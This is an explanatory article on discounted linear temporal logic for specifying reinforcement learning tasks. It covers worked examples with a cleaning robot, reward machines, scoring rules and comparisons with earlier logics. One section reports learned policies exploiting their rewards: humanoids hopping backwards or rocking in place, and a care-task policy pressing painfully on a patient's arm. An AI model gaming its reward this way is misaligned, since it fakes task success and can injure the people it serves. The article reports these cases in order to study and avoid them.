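# Discounted Linear Temporal Logic as a Task Language for Reinforcement Learning

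## Describing tasks by formulas and by rewards

Discounted linear temporal logic (discounted LTL) is a formal language for stating what an agent should do over time. It belongs to a family of logics that computer scientists developed for checking hardware and software. More recently, discounted LTL has been used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know. The task is usually defined by rewards, which are numbers the agent receives step by step. A formula of discounted LTL instead states the task as a whole and assigns each possible course of events a number between 0 and 1. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced the logic to measure how well a system meets its specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani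 and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to reinforcement learning with small changes.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

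A cleaning robot has to reach its charger and avoid the stairs. It starts in a hall, where it has two actions. Action a₁ takes it across the top of the stairs for one time step and then to the charger. Action a₂ takes it through a corridor to the charger, but with probability p it slips on the way and falls into the stairwell, where it stays forever. It also stays at the charger once it gets there. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses an MDP of this form, with a goal and some bad states in place of the charger and the stairs.

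A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each action, though many policies depend only on the current state. An MDP and a policy together produce runs, which are infinite sequences of states and actions.

Formulas do not mention states directly. They mention propositions, which are true or false in each state; the robot needs two, *stairs* and *charger*. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. The top of the stairs and the stairwell both have the label {*stairs*}, the charger has {*charger*}, and the hall and the corridor have the empty set ∅. The labels turn a run into a trace, the infinite sequence of sets of propositions true at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. The robot can produce only these traces:

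- with a₁: ∅, {*stairs*}, {*charger*}, {*charger*}, …
- with a₂ and no slip: ∅, ∅, {*charger*}, {*charger*}, …
- with a₂ and a slip: ∅, {*stairs*}, {*stairs*}, {*stairs*}, …

Since a formula refers only to propositions, the same formula applies in any building whose states carry these labels.

### Hand-written rewards

In the usual approach a designer attaches a reward to each transition, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of the rewards c₀, c₁, c₂, … that it collects:

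c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + λ³c₃ + …

The discount factor λ is a number below 1. At λ = 0.8, a reward of 1 is worth 0.64 after two steps and about 0.11 after ten. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − λ), or 5 when λ = 0.8.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to maximise its chance of reaching the charger without ever touching the stairs. Action a₁ never achieves this and a₂ achieves it with probability 1 − p, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1. The designer pays 1 on arrival at the charger and deducts a penalty r for every step on the stairs. The expected discounted sums are then

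- for a₁: λ² − λr
- for a₂: (1 − p)λ² − pλr/(1 − λ)

and a₂ comes out ahead exactly when r(1 − p/(1 − λ)) > pλ. With λ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 does the job, as Littman and colleagues report. At p = 0.3 the bracket on the left is negative and no penalty works at all; the designer would have to pay the robot more than 0.48 for each step on the stairs. The approach breaks down at p = 1 − λ, here 0.2. The trouble is that the penalty grows with the number of steps on the stairs. Action a₁ costs one certain step there, while a₂ at p = 0.3 costs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 steps on average, and the designer cares only whether the number is zero. A penalty that works in one building thus fails in another with a more slippery floor.

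Most designers adjust the rewards until the behaviour looks right instead of doing this algebra. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published work on driving. For eight publications, the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and in every case they had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error.

Language models now do much of this tuning, but agents still exploit the resulting rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. It also found that policies could exploit the rewards supplied with the benchmarks. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted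 policies earned comparable reward by hopping backwards on the walking task and rocking in place on the crawling task. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but the failure to crawl is obvious without a rating. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

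Such exploits are more common with some methods than with others. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that 10.4% of the reward functions that the automatic method Eureka wrote for 20 manipulation tasks gave high reward to agents that failed the task. For a second method, URDP, the figure was 4.7%. Describing the goal to the model at length does not always help. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried this on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. They found that an extremely detailed description often produced a reward function no better aligned with the goal than one written without any description of it.

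### Linear temporal logic

A designer can instead write down the task itself as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from work on program verification in the 1970s. LTL formulas consist of propositions, the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and temporal operators, which refer to later positions in the trace.

| Formula | Name | Reading on the robot |
|---|---|---|
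| X *stairs* | next | One step from now the robot is on the stairs. |
| ¬*stairs* U *charger* | until | The robot reaches the charger, and keeps off the stairs until it does. |
| F *charger* | eventually | The robot is at the charger now or at some later step. |
| G ¬*stairs* | always | The robot is never on the stairs. |
| GF *charger* | infinitely often | However long one waits, the robot will be at the charger again. |
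| FG *charger* | eventually forever | From some step on, the robot never leaves the charger. |

Only "next" and "until" are basic operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds if its negation never does. In the last two rows, the order of F and G matters. In a larger building, a robot that goes back and forth forever between its charger and the rooms satisfies GF *charger* but violates FG *charger*. The until formula still permits the robot to fall down the stairs after its first visit to the charger. A designer can exclude this by writing F *charger* ∧ G ¬*stairs*.

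Many textbook reinforcement learning problems can be written as short formulas. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, as G *up*. They write Mountain-Car, where a weak car must get to the top of a hill, as F *goal*, and the task of swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as FG *up*. A taxi ride is F(*pickup* ∧ F *dropoff*). The formula G(*low battery* → F *charger*) requires the agent to visit the charger eventually whenever the battery runs low.

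Because the environment is stochastic, the agent aims to maximise the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that the trace satisfies the formula. For ¬*stairs* U *charger*, this probability is 0 with a₁ and 1 − p with a₂. Action a₂ is therefore better for every p below 1, and the designer has no penalty to tune.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, give further reasons for preferring formulas. People find it more natural to say "always avoid obstacles and reach these targets in this order" than to assign a reward to each transition. Someone other than the designer can check the finished policy against the formula. And because the learning algorithm has the formula from the start, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring, it can use the formula's structure to break the task into parts. *DeepLTL*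 (2024) goes further and trains an agent on a distribution of formulas rather than a single task.

A formula can still fail to capture what its designer meant. A humanoid that hops backwards to the far side of the room satisfies F *far side* as well as one that walks. The requirement G *gentle* would have ruled out the painful scratching, but only if the designer had thought of it and the robot had a force sensor to tell when *gentle* is true. With a formula, though, people can find such an omission by reading the formula rather than by observing the behaviour that emerges from a dozen weights.

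### Reward machines

Most learning algorithms need rewards, so the formula must still be translated into them. The penalty scheme failed because it had no memory, and whether the robot should be rewarded for reaching the charger depends on whether it touched the stairs earlier. A reward machine supplies this memory. It is a finite automaton that reads the trace and outputs a reward on each transition. Alur and colleagues (2023) define it as a tuple (Q, δ, r, q₀, λ) with a finite set of states Q, a transition function δ, a reward function r, an initial state q₀ and a discount factor λ. At step t the machine is in state qₜ and reads the set σₜ of propositions true at that step. It outputs the reward cₜ = r(qₜ, σₜ) and moves to qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, σₜ). The value of a trace is the discounted sum of these rewards.

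Two states are enough for the robot:

| Machine state | Reads | Pays | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (task open) | *charger* | 1 | q₁ |
| q₀ (task open) | *stairs* | 0 | q₁ |
| q₀ (task open) | neither | 0 | q₀ |
| q₁ (task closed) | anything | 0 | q₁ |

A trace is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches the charger at step n without having touched the stairs, and 0 otherwise. Action a₁ therefore earns 0, and a₂ earns (1 − p)λ² on average. For any positive λ and any p below 1, a₂ is now the robot's best choice, which no penalty could achieve at p = 0.3.

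An agent with such a machine has to keep track of the machine's state as well as its own position. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee for an office. The robot earns a reward for reaching the office only if it has already picked up the coffee, so it takes both the robot's position and the machine's state to determine the reward. The agent can treat each pair of position and machine state as a state of a larger MDP, to which the usual algorithms for discounted rewards apply. But a finite machine cannot keep an unbounded count of how often the robot has visited a place.

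### When rewards stand in for a formula

Alur and colleagues (2021) define a correct reduction of a formula to rewards as one in which every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the designer does not know them when setting up the rewards.

The two-state machine does not meet this standard. Suppose the robot has a third action a₃, a detour that never leads to a slip but reaches the charger only at step 3. The detour satisfies ¬*stairs* U *charger* with probability 1, so it is the best policy for the formula. The machine gives an expected reward of λ³ for the detour and (1 − p)λ² for the corridor. With p = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, these are 0.512 and 0.576, so the robot takes the risky corridor. The detour has the higher expected reward only if λ exceeds 1 − p, and the designer would need to know p to choose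 such a λ.

The designer may instead accept a small risk in return for a faster arrival. Plain LTL cannot express this preference, since a trace either satisfies a formula or does not. A robot that reaches the charger at step 2 and one that reaches it at step two million both satisfy F *charger*. Almagor and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer every request with a grant or a denial, G(*request* → F(*grant* ∨ *deny*)). A system that answers promptly and one with endless queues can both satisfy this formula. Deadlines help only in part. Repeated use of X can express "within three steps", but this divides the future into finitely many zones, and the difference between near and far is gradual. Plain LTL also does not distinguish early failures from late ones, since a fall at step 1 and a fall at step 10,000 both violate G ¬*stairs*.

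Plain LTL also makes learning difficult. The usual standard for a learning algorithm is PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In each round the algorithm takes one step in the environment, or returns to the initial state, and then outputs the policy it currently estimates to be best. The user chooses how far a policy may fall short of the best possible value and still count as near-optimal, and how large a chance of failure is acceptable. The algorithm is PAC-MDP if, except with that chance of failure, the number of rounds in which it outputs a policy that is not near-optimal stays within a bound. Those rounds may occur at any time. The bound may depend on these two tolerances, the numbers of states and actions, and the size of the task description, but not on the transition probabilities. PAC-MDP algorithms exist for discounted sums of rewards, but Yang and colleagues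 proved that for plain LTL such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

Discounted LTL keeps the syntax of LTL but adds discount factors to the temporal operators. Each trace receives a satisfaction value between 0 and 1, which is higher when good events happen sooner and bad events happen later. The agent tries to maximise the expected satisfaction value. When all the operators share one discount factor, there is a reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the satisfaction value on every trace, so an optimal policy for the rewards is also optimal for the formula.

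## How discounted LTL scores a sequence of events

Alur and colleagues define the formulas of discounted LTL by the grammar

φ := p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X_λ φ | φ U_λ φ

The vertical bars separate the forms a formula can take. The subscript λ is the operator's discount factor, which is at least 0 and below 1. Operators in the same formula may have different factors.

The original logic of Almagor and colleagues did not discount "next", included an ordinary "until" beside the discounted one, and allowed discount curves other than powers of λ. Alur and colleagues discount every temporal operator, always by powers of λ, which is called strict discounting. The discounting is uniform if all the operators in a formula also share one factor. In the formulas below, F₁ and G₂ have the factors λ₁ and λ₂, and operators without a number share a single factor λ.

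### The scoring rules

Let V(φ, i) be the value of φ on the part of the trace that begins at step i. The satisfaction value of the whole trace is V(φ, 0).

| Formula | Value V(·, 0) |
|---|---|
| p | 1 if p is true at step 0, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − V(φ, 0) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max{V(φ, 0), V(ψ, 0)} |
| φ ∧ ψ | min{V(φ, 0), V(ψ, 0)} |
| φ → ψ | max{1 − V(φ, 0), V(ψ, 0)} |
| X φ | λ · V(φ, 1) |
| φ U ψ | supremum over i ≥ 0 of min{λⁱ · V(ψ, i), min over j < i of λʲ · V(φ, j)} |

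The same rules apply at a later starting point, with the steps counted from there. Conjunction and implication are abbreviations. Since φ ∧ ψ stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), if φ has value x and ψ has value y, then φ ∧ ψ has value 1 − max{1 − x, 1 − y} = min{x, y}.

The connectives do not discount. Applied to values of 0 and 1, they reproduce the ordinary truth tables, so only temporal operators can introduce intermediate values. For example, p ∨ X q scores 1 if p is true at step 0, λ if p is false at step 0 but q is true at step 1, and 0 otherwise. If every λ were 1, the rules would reduce to those of plain LTL.

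The rule for "φ until ψ" gives a score to each step i at which ψ could count. This score is the smallest of the value of ψ at step i, multiplied by λⁱ, and the values of φ at each earlier step j, multiplied by λʲ. The formula's score is the supremum of these scores over all i, which is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Under strict discounting, some step always reaches the supremum, because the score for step i is at most λⁱ, which tends to 0 as i grows, so sufficiently late steps cannot beat the best earlier score.

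With λ = 0.9, the formula ¬*stairs* U *charger* gives the cleaning robot a score of 0.81 if it goes through the corridor without slipping and reaches the charger at step 2. For i = 2, the right-hand side contributes 0.9² = 0.81 and the left-hand side contributes 1 and 0.9, so the minimum is 0.81. Choosing i = 3 would give only 0.729. If the robot crosses the stairs instead, it also reaches the charger at step 2, but the left-hand side contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 at step 1. The whole trace then scores 0, because that zero is included in the minimum for every i from 2 on, and the robot has not yet reached the charger at i = 0 or i = 1. In general, the formula scores λⁿ if the robot first reaches the charger at step n without touching the stairs, and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the reward given by the two-state reward machine described earlier.

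The discount on the left-hand side of "until" has no effect when φ is a proposition. If φ holds at every step before i, the smallest left-hand term is λⁱ⁻¹, which is larger than λⁱ and so is never the minimum. If φ fails at one of those steps, the term for that step is 0 with or without the discount. The left-hand discount changes the score only when φ contains a temporal operator and takes a value between 0 and 1.

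### Eventually and always

Since F φ abbreviates "true U φ", the left-hand terms are now λʲ for j < i, all larger than λⁱ, and they drop out of the minimum:

V(F φ, 0) = supremum over i of λⁱ · V(φ, i)

If φ is a proposition p, the term for step i is λⁱ if p is true at that step and 0 otherwise. The largest term comes from the first step n at which p is true, so F p has value λⁿ, or 0 if p is never true.

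G φ stands for ¬F¬φ. Substituting 1 − V(φ, i) into the rule for F and subtracting the result from 1 gives

V(G φ, 0) = infimum over i of 1 − λⁱ · (1 − V(φ, i))

where the infimum is the largest number that no term falls below. For a proposition, the smallest term belongs to the first failure. G p is worth 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p is false, and 1 if p never fails. As Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, put it for λ = ½, a violation in the far future has only a small negative impact.

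With λ = 0.9, F p has the value 0.590 if p first becomes true at step 5, and G p has the value 0.410 if p first becomes false at step 5. Later events don't change either score. A robot that strays onto the stairs only at step 5 gets the same 0.410 for G ¬*stairs* as one that falls at step 5 and stays at the bottom. The hand-written penalty discussed earlier had the opposite fault, since it grew with every step the robot spent there.

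For F p, maximising the satisfaction value is a familiar reinforcement learning objective in which the agent receives a single reward of 1, discounted by the time it takes to earn it. *DeepLTL* notes that its training objective matches discounted LTL for this formula, and leaves how the two relate for more complex formulas to later work.

The factor λ is easier to judge by its half-life, the number of steps after which λⁿ has fallen to one half:

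half-life = log 0.5 / log λ

The half-life is about 6.6 steps at λ = 0.9 and 69 steps at λ = 0.99. A goal reached after one half-life scores 0.5, and one reached after two scores 0.25. For G, the score rises the longer the condition holds, so a robot that stays off the stairs for one half-life before falling scores 0.5, and one that stays off for two scores 0.75.

A designer can choose a half-life of h steps and set λ = 0.5^(1/h). If the robot's controller takes ten steps per second, λ = 0.99 gives a half-life of about seven seconds. A half-life of one hour is 36,000 steps, which requires λ ≈ 0.99998. The designer also has to recalculate λ whenever the step length changes, because doubling the steps per second with the same λ halves the half-life in seconds.

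On a given trace, raising λ increases the value of F p but decreases the value of G p, unless p never fails. For example, if p holds for ten steps and then fails, the value of G p is 0.651 at λ = 0.9 and 0.096 at λ = 0.99.

### Nested formulas

The rule for F applies to any formula inside it, including one that begins with G. For F₁G₂ p, each step i scores λ₁ⁱ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), where m is the number of steps for which p stays true from step i on. Within an unbroken block of p, a later starting step loses on both counts: λ₁ⁱ is smaller and m is shorter. Only the first step of each block can therefore matter. A block of length m that starts at step n is worth

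λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ)

and the trace receives the value of its best block. A block that never ends is worth λ₁ⁿ.

Alur and colleagues explain that the outer factor λ₁ sets how much it matters that the block starts early, and the inner factor λ₂ sets how much it matters that the block is long. For example, p might be true only from step 2 to step 11 in a first trace, a block of length 10, and only from step 10 to step 49 in a second, a block of length 40.

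| λ₁ (start) | λ₂ (length) | Steps 2–11 | Steps 10–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.528 | 0.344 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.638 | 0.891 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.077 | 0.115 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.094 | 0.299 |

When both factors are 0.9, ten steps of p score 65% as much as an endless block, so the trace with the early start scores higher. Raising either factor to 0.99 reverses the order. With λ₁ = 0.99, starting late lowers the score only slightly. With λ₂ = 0.99, ten steps of p score almost nothing, and the longer block scores higher even though it gets only a third of the score of an endless one. Neither trace satisfies FG p in plain LTL, because p stops holding in both. Under discounting, an early block that ends can even score higher than a late block that never ends.

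GF p needs no new calculation, because G₁F₂ p is the same as ¬F₁G₂ ¬p. A gap of m steps without p, starting at step n, has a penalty of λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ). If p stays false from step n onward, the penalty is λ₁ⁿ. The value of F₁G₂ ¬p is the largest of these penalties, and the value of GF p is 1 minus that.

Alur and colleagues describe λ₁ here as a preference for a larger total number of p's, and λ₂ as a preference for shorter intervals between them. The total does not enter the calculation, so the first half of this description is easy to misread. Suppose both factors are 0.9. In one trace, p is true at every even step, so each gap has length 1. The first gap, at step 1, has the largest penalty, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives a value of 0.91. In another trace, p is true at every step except steps 1 to 5. The penalty for that single gap is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.369, which gives a value of 0.631.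 The first trace scores higher because its worst gap has a smaller penalty, even though p occurs only 50 times in its first hundred steps, compared with 95 times in the second trace.

An agent improves its score only by shortening or delaying the gap with the largest penalty, so filling the others does not help. A high λ₁ keeps the penalty for late gaps high, so the agent has to keep visiting p for longer before it can stop without a large penalty.

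These are the values at λ = 0.9 throughout:

| Formula | Trace | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | p first true at step 5 | 0.9⁵ | 0.590 |
| G p | p first false at step 5 | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 0.410 |
| FG p | p true only from step 2 to step 11 | 0.9² × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) | 0.528 |
| GF p | p false only from step 1 to step 5 | 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁵) | 0.631 |

Tasks with several stages are scored in the same way. The taxi ride F₁(*pickup* ∧ F₂ *dropoff*), with one pickup at step n and one dropoff at step m, is worth λ₁ⁿ · λ₂ᵐ⁻ⁿ. λ₁ discounts the time the passenger spends waiting, and λ₂ discounts the time in the car. If both are 0.9, the score depends only on the arrival time, so a ride that ends at step 10 scores 0.349 whether the pickup was at step 3 or step 8. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the early pickup scores 0.679 and the late one 0.422. A designer can therefore use different factors to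 penalize waiting more than riding.

The value of G(*low battery* → F *charger*) depends on the worst delay after a warning. Each step i at which the battery is low has a penalty of λ₁ⁱ(1 − λ₂ᵈ), where d is the number of steps until the robot next reaches the charger, and the value is 1 minus the largest penalty. If the warning comes at step 4 and the robot reaches the charger at step 7, the value with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.822. If the battery never runs low, the value is 1.

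Almagor and colleagues give a more elaborate example from storage hardware. Bits on a disk flip at random, and an error-correcting procedure repairs them. The procedure makes the errors worse at first and helps only if it runs for long enough. Their formula is GF(*init* ∧ ¬F *terminate*), with separate discounts on the two F operators. The score is higher when the procedure starts more often and when each run lasts longer. They leave the outermost G undiscounted, so a long wait for a good run lowers the score as much at the millionth step as at the first. The strict discounting of Alur and colleagues does not allow this, so what happens to the disk later affects the score less and less.

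### Laws of LTL that fail

In plain LTL, "it is not the case that p holds next" means the same as "next, p does not hold". ¬X p and X ¬p are interchangeable. In discounted LTL they differ:

| | ¬X p | X ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| p true at step 1 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| p false at step 1 | 1 | λ |

The formula ¬Xφ always scores 1 − λ more than X¬φ, because X moves every value towards 0, and negating the result turns this into a move towards 1. The dual of Xφ is therefore ¬X¬φ, which has the value λ · V(φ, 1) + (1 − λ). *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) treats the scalings λx and λx + (1 − λ) as a pair of dual operators. The first lowers the degree of truth, and the second lowers the degree of falsehood. In that paper's discounted logic, the ordinary "next" has no discount, so ¬Xφ and X¬φ still have the same value.

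Other laws fail too. In plain LTL, G can be unrolled one step at a time because G p is equivalent to p ∧ XG p. In discounted LTL, if p is true forever, G p has value 1 but p ∧ XG p has value only λ. The correct unrolling is p ∧ ¬X¬G p. F still unrolls as usual, since F φ and φ ∨ XF φ always have the same value, provided F and X share the same discount factor. "Until" also unrolls as usual, into ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)), but this requires a discount on its left-hand side. X multiplies the whole remaining "until" by λ, including the left-hand terms, so the definition must give those terms the same powers of λ.

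A designer who rewrites a formula by the rules of plain LTL may therefore change the task. Suppose the robot must keep its arm up from step 0 to step 4. One way to write this is

*up* ∧ X(*up* ∧ X(*up* ∧ X(*up* ∧ X *up*)))

With λ = 0.9 a perfect trace scores 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and a trace with any failure in those five steps scores 0. The designer could also write that the arm is never down in this period:

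¬(*down* ∨ X(*down* ∨ X(*down* ∨ X(*down* ∨ X *down*))))

where *down* means ¬*up*. Now a perfect trace scores 1, and one that fails first at step n scores 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.344 for n = 4. In plain LTL the two formulas are equivalent. In discounted LTL the first treats the period as a goal to complete and the second as a failure to put off.

Contradictions can also have a positive value in discounted LTL. No trace satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p in plain LTL, because F ¬p is the negation of G p. In discounted LTL, a trace on which p first fails at step n scores min{1 − λⁿ, λⁿ}. At λ = 0.9, the highest score is 0.478, at n = 7. The agent gets partial credit for keeping p true for a while and then making it false reasonably soon, which affects the policies it needs.

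If x is the value of φ, then φ ∧ ¬φ has the value min{x, 1 − x}, which has a maximum of ½. The formula φ ∨ ¬φ, which is always true in plain LTL, can have a value as low as ½. Contradictions can score above ½ when G and F have different discount factors. Suppose G has the factor 0.5 and F the factor 0.99, and p first fails at step n. As n grows, the value of G p rises quickly and the value of F ¬p falls slowly. At n = 5 they are 0.969 and 0.951, so G p ∧ F ¬p has a value of 0.951. A high satisfaction value is then not evidence that the formula holds, or even that it could hold.

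Many laws of ordinary LTL still hold. A double negation cancels, and negation still turns "and" into "or" and vice versa. If all the operators have the same factor, F(p ∨ q) equals F p ∨ F q, and repeating F changes nothing. With two different factors, F₁F₂ p has the same value as a single F with the larger factor, because the whole delay can be assigned to the operator that discounts less.

### The value of a policy

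Alur and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected satisfaction value of its trace, which is the average of V(φ, 0) over all traces, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected value.

In plain LTL every trace is worth 0 or 1, so the average value over traces is the probability of satisfying the formula. In discounted LTL the average also depends on the quality of success, which in this example is how soon the robot reaches the charger. For ¬*stairs* U *charger* at λ = 0.9, the detour, where the robot never slips, has the value 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot slips in the corridor with probability 0.1, the corridor has the value 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 as well. The two routes are therefore equally good under this formula, although their success rates are 100% and 90%, neither of which is 0.729.

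Under some formulas, a policy with no chance of success can score higher than one that might succeed. On the three traces that the robot can produce with its first two actions, F *charger* ∧ G ¬*stairs* is true in plain LTL exactly when the "until" formula is, but the discounted scores differ. Crossing the top of the stairs now scores min{0.81, 0.1} = 0.1, because the robot stayed off the stairs for one step before failing. The corridor's expected score is still 0.81(1 − p). If the floor is slippery enough that p exceeds 0.877, the robot scores higher by crossing the stairs, even though this always violates the formula. With the "until" formula, it would choose the corridor for every p below 1.

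Because conjunction takes the minimum, the 0.81 that the robot earned for reaching the charger did not affect its score. The logic of Alur and colleagues has no averaging operator, but Nakagawa and Hasuo study a version in which a designer can average two values instead. They are motivated by the same kind of task, where one event should come as soon as possible and another as late as possible. An equally weighted average would give the crossing (0.81 + 0.1)/2 = 0.455. It would also make the robot less careful, because crossing the stairs would become the better choice once p exceeds about 0.53.

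Taking expectations also gives the agent an attitude to risk that is not explicit in the formula. For example, a robot may have two routes to the charger, one that always takes 11 steps and one that takes 2 or 20 steps with equal probability, which is also 11 on average. At λ = 0.9, the steady route scores 0.314 for F *charger* and the erratic one 0.466, so the agent prefers the erratic route. Arriving early gains more than arriving late loses because λⁿ flattens out as n grows. With G ¬*stairs* the preference is reversed. A robot that is sure to fall at step 11 scores 0.686, while one that falls at step 2 or step 20 with equal probability scores 0.534. The agent is therefore risk-seeking about when it succeeds and risk-averse about when it fails, so a designer who chooses between F and G is also choosing the agent's attitude to risk.

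## Earlier discounted logics and how systems are checked against them

Earlier discounted logics differ from that of Alur and colleagues in three ways: which operators they discount, what form the discounts take, and whether values add up over time. These differences determine what a designer can specify and whether an algorithm can check a system against that specification.

### The first discounted logics

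De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar proposed discounting for formal verification in *Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* (2003). They worked with the μ-calculus, a logic that defines temporal properties by recursive equations. For example, "p eventually" is the smallest solution x of "x holds now if p holds now or x holds at the next step". In the discounted version, each unrolling of the equation multiplies the value by a factor λ, where 0 < λ ≤ 1, so reaching p after n steps has value λⁿ. Values do not accumulate, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary "eventually". Their algorithm computes the value of a formula to any desired precision. Every LTL formula can be translated into the μ-calculus, so this already gave an approximate way to check discounted LTL, but Almagor and colleagues point out that the translation can make formulas exponentially longer.

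In 2004 the same three researchers, with Faella and Stoelinga, added discounting to computation tree logic (CTL). CTL describes the tree of possible futures that branch off from a state, whereas LTL describes a single trace. They wanted a logic in which a small error in the model changes the value of a formula only slightly. Every operator on paths has a discount parameter, so the ordinary "eventually" is available only where that parameter may equal 1. The logic also has a weighted-average operator, which lets values along a path accumulate. Checking a system takes polynomial time, but even undiscounted CTL cannot express some properties, such as FG p.

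Mandrali (2012) applied discounting to LTL itself and used discounted sums, so repeated events add to the value. If p is true at steps 2 and 3 and λ = 0.9, a discounted sum that counts 1 for each p comes to 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539, while the discounted "eventually" of Alur and colleagues gives 0.81 however often p recurs. In Mandrali's logic the discounted operators replace the ordinary ones, so a designer cannot require that p happen at some point regardless of when. The logic does have a clean algebra. Mandrali translated a fragment of it into weighted Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and compute discounted sums. She also proved that, up to a relabelling of the input letters, the fragment covers everything such automata can compute. She did not study how to check a system against a formula.

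Almagor and colleagues returned to values that do not accumulate and kept the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. In the rest of this section, operators without a subscript are undiscounted, F_η uses the discount function η, and F_0.9 uses the discount 0.9ⁱ.

The discount function η can be any strictly decreasing function from step numbers to values between 0 and 1 that tends to 0. The scoring rule for "until" is the one given earlier, with η(i) in place of λⁱ. For example, η(i) = 1/(i + 1) falls quickly at first and slowly later. It is ½ at step 1 and still about 0.01 at step 100, while 0.9¹⁰⁰ is below 0.00003. Powers of λ are more practical for algorithms because, after k steps, the rest of the curve is the original curve multiplied by λᵏ, so an algorithm only has to rescale. With 1/(i + 1), the rest of the curve has a different shape after every step.

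Discounting towards 0 treats an event that never happens as a failure, which is wrong when the event is an optional bonus. Almagor and colleagues therefore also define an operator whose value tends to some other number z. Their example is a scheduler that may run a disk defragmenter, but only when it can do so without hindering other processes. With z = ½, never running the defragmenter scores ½, and running it at step i scores (1 + η(i))/2. If η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, a run at step 5 scores 0.795. They also allow discounted operators that refer to the past, and propositions with values between 0 and 1. Another operator multiplies the value of a subformula by a constant, so a designer can give an immediate response a value of 1 and a response one step late at most ⅔.

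### Operators that expire at random

In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, a formula is either true or false, but its deadlines are random. Each temporal operator has a time window that closes with probability μ after every step. F_μ p is true if p occurs before the window closes, and G_μ p is true if p does not fail before then. The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true, given the randomness of both the environment and the windows.

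For simple formulas, this gives the same values as discounting. A window stays open for n steps with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. If p first becomes true at step n, F_μ p holds with this probability, which is the discounted value with λ = 1 − μ. If p first fails at step n, G_μ p holds with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which also matches the discounted value. All temporal operators in geometric LTL expire, so it has no ordinary "eventually".

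To find a policy, Littman and colleagues translate the formula into a small MDP with an accepting state and a rejecting state. They combine it with the environment, attach a reward of 1 to acceptance, and solve the result. They tried this on two grids of 25 cells. The agent had to reach a red cell without entering a blue one and then go to a green cell:

(¬*blue* U_μ *red*) ∧ F_μ(*red* ∧ F_μ *green*)

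Moves went in a wrong direction with probability 0.02. Combined with the formula, each grid became an MDP with 98 states. In the first grid, the optimal policy went to red and then to green, avoiding dangerous cells where it could. In the second grid, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The agent walked around the wall to reach red and then through it to reach green, because the formula forbids blue only until red. With plain rewards for red and green cells, the agent could sensibly have stopped at either one. The translation thus produces the intended behaviour when the transition probabilities are known. Littman and colleagues did not report learning runs or comparisons with other methods.

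The meaning of nested operators is much less clear. Suppose p is true at every step, and consider F_μ G_μ p with μ = 0.1 for both operators. Discounted LTL gives F_0.9 G_0.9 p the value 1 on this trace, since p never fails. The construction of Littman and colleagues gives a probability of only 0.526. It counts G_μ p as achieved only once the window of G has closed, and this has to happen before the window of F closes. At each step, the window of G closes with probability 0.1, which is a success. If it stays open, the window of F closes with probability 0.1, which is a failure. The overall probability of success is therefore

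0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.526

A designer who wants p to stay true for longer might lower the μ of G to 0.01. The probability then drops to 0.092, although p is still true at every step.

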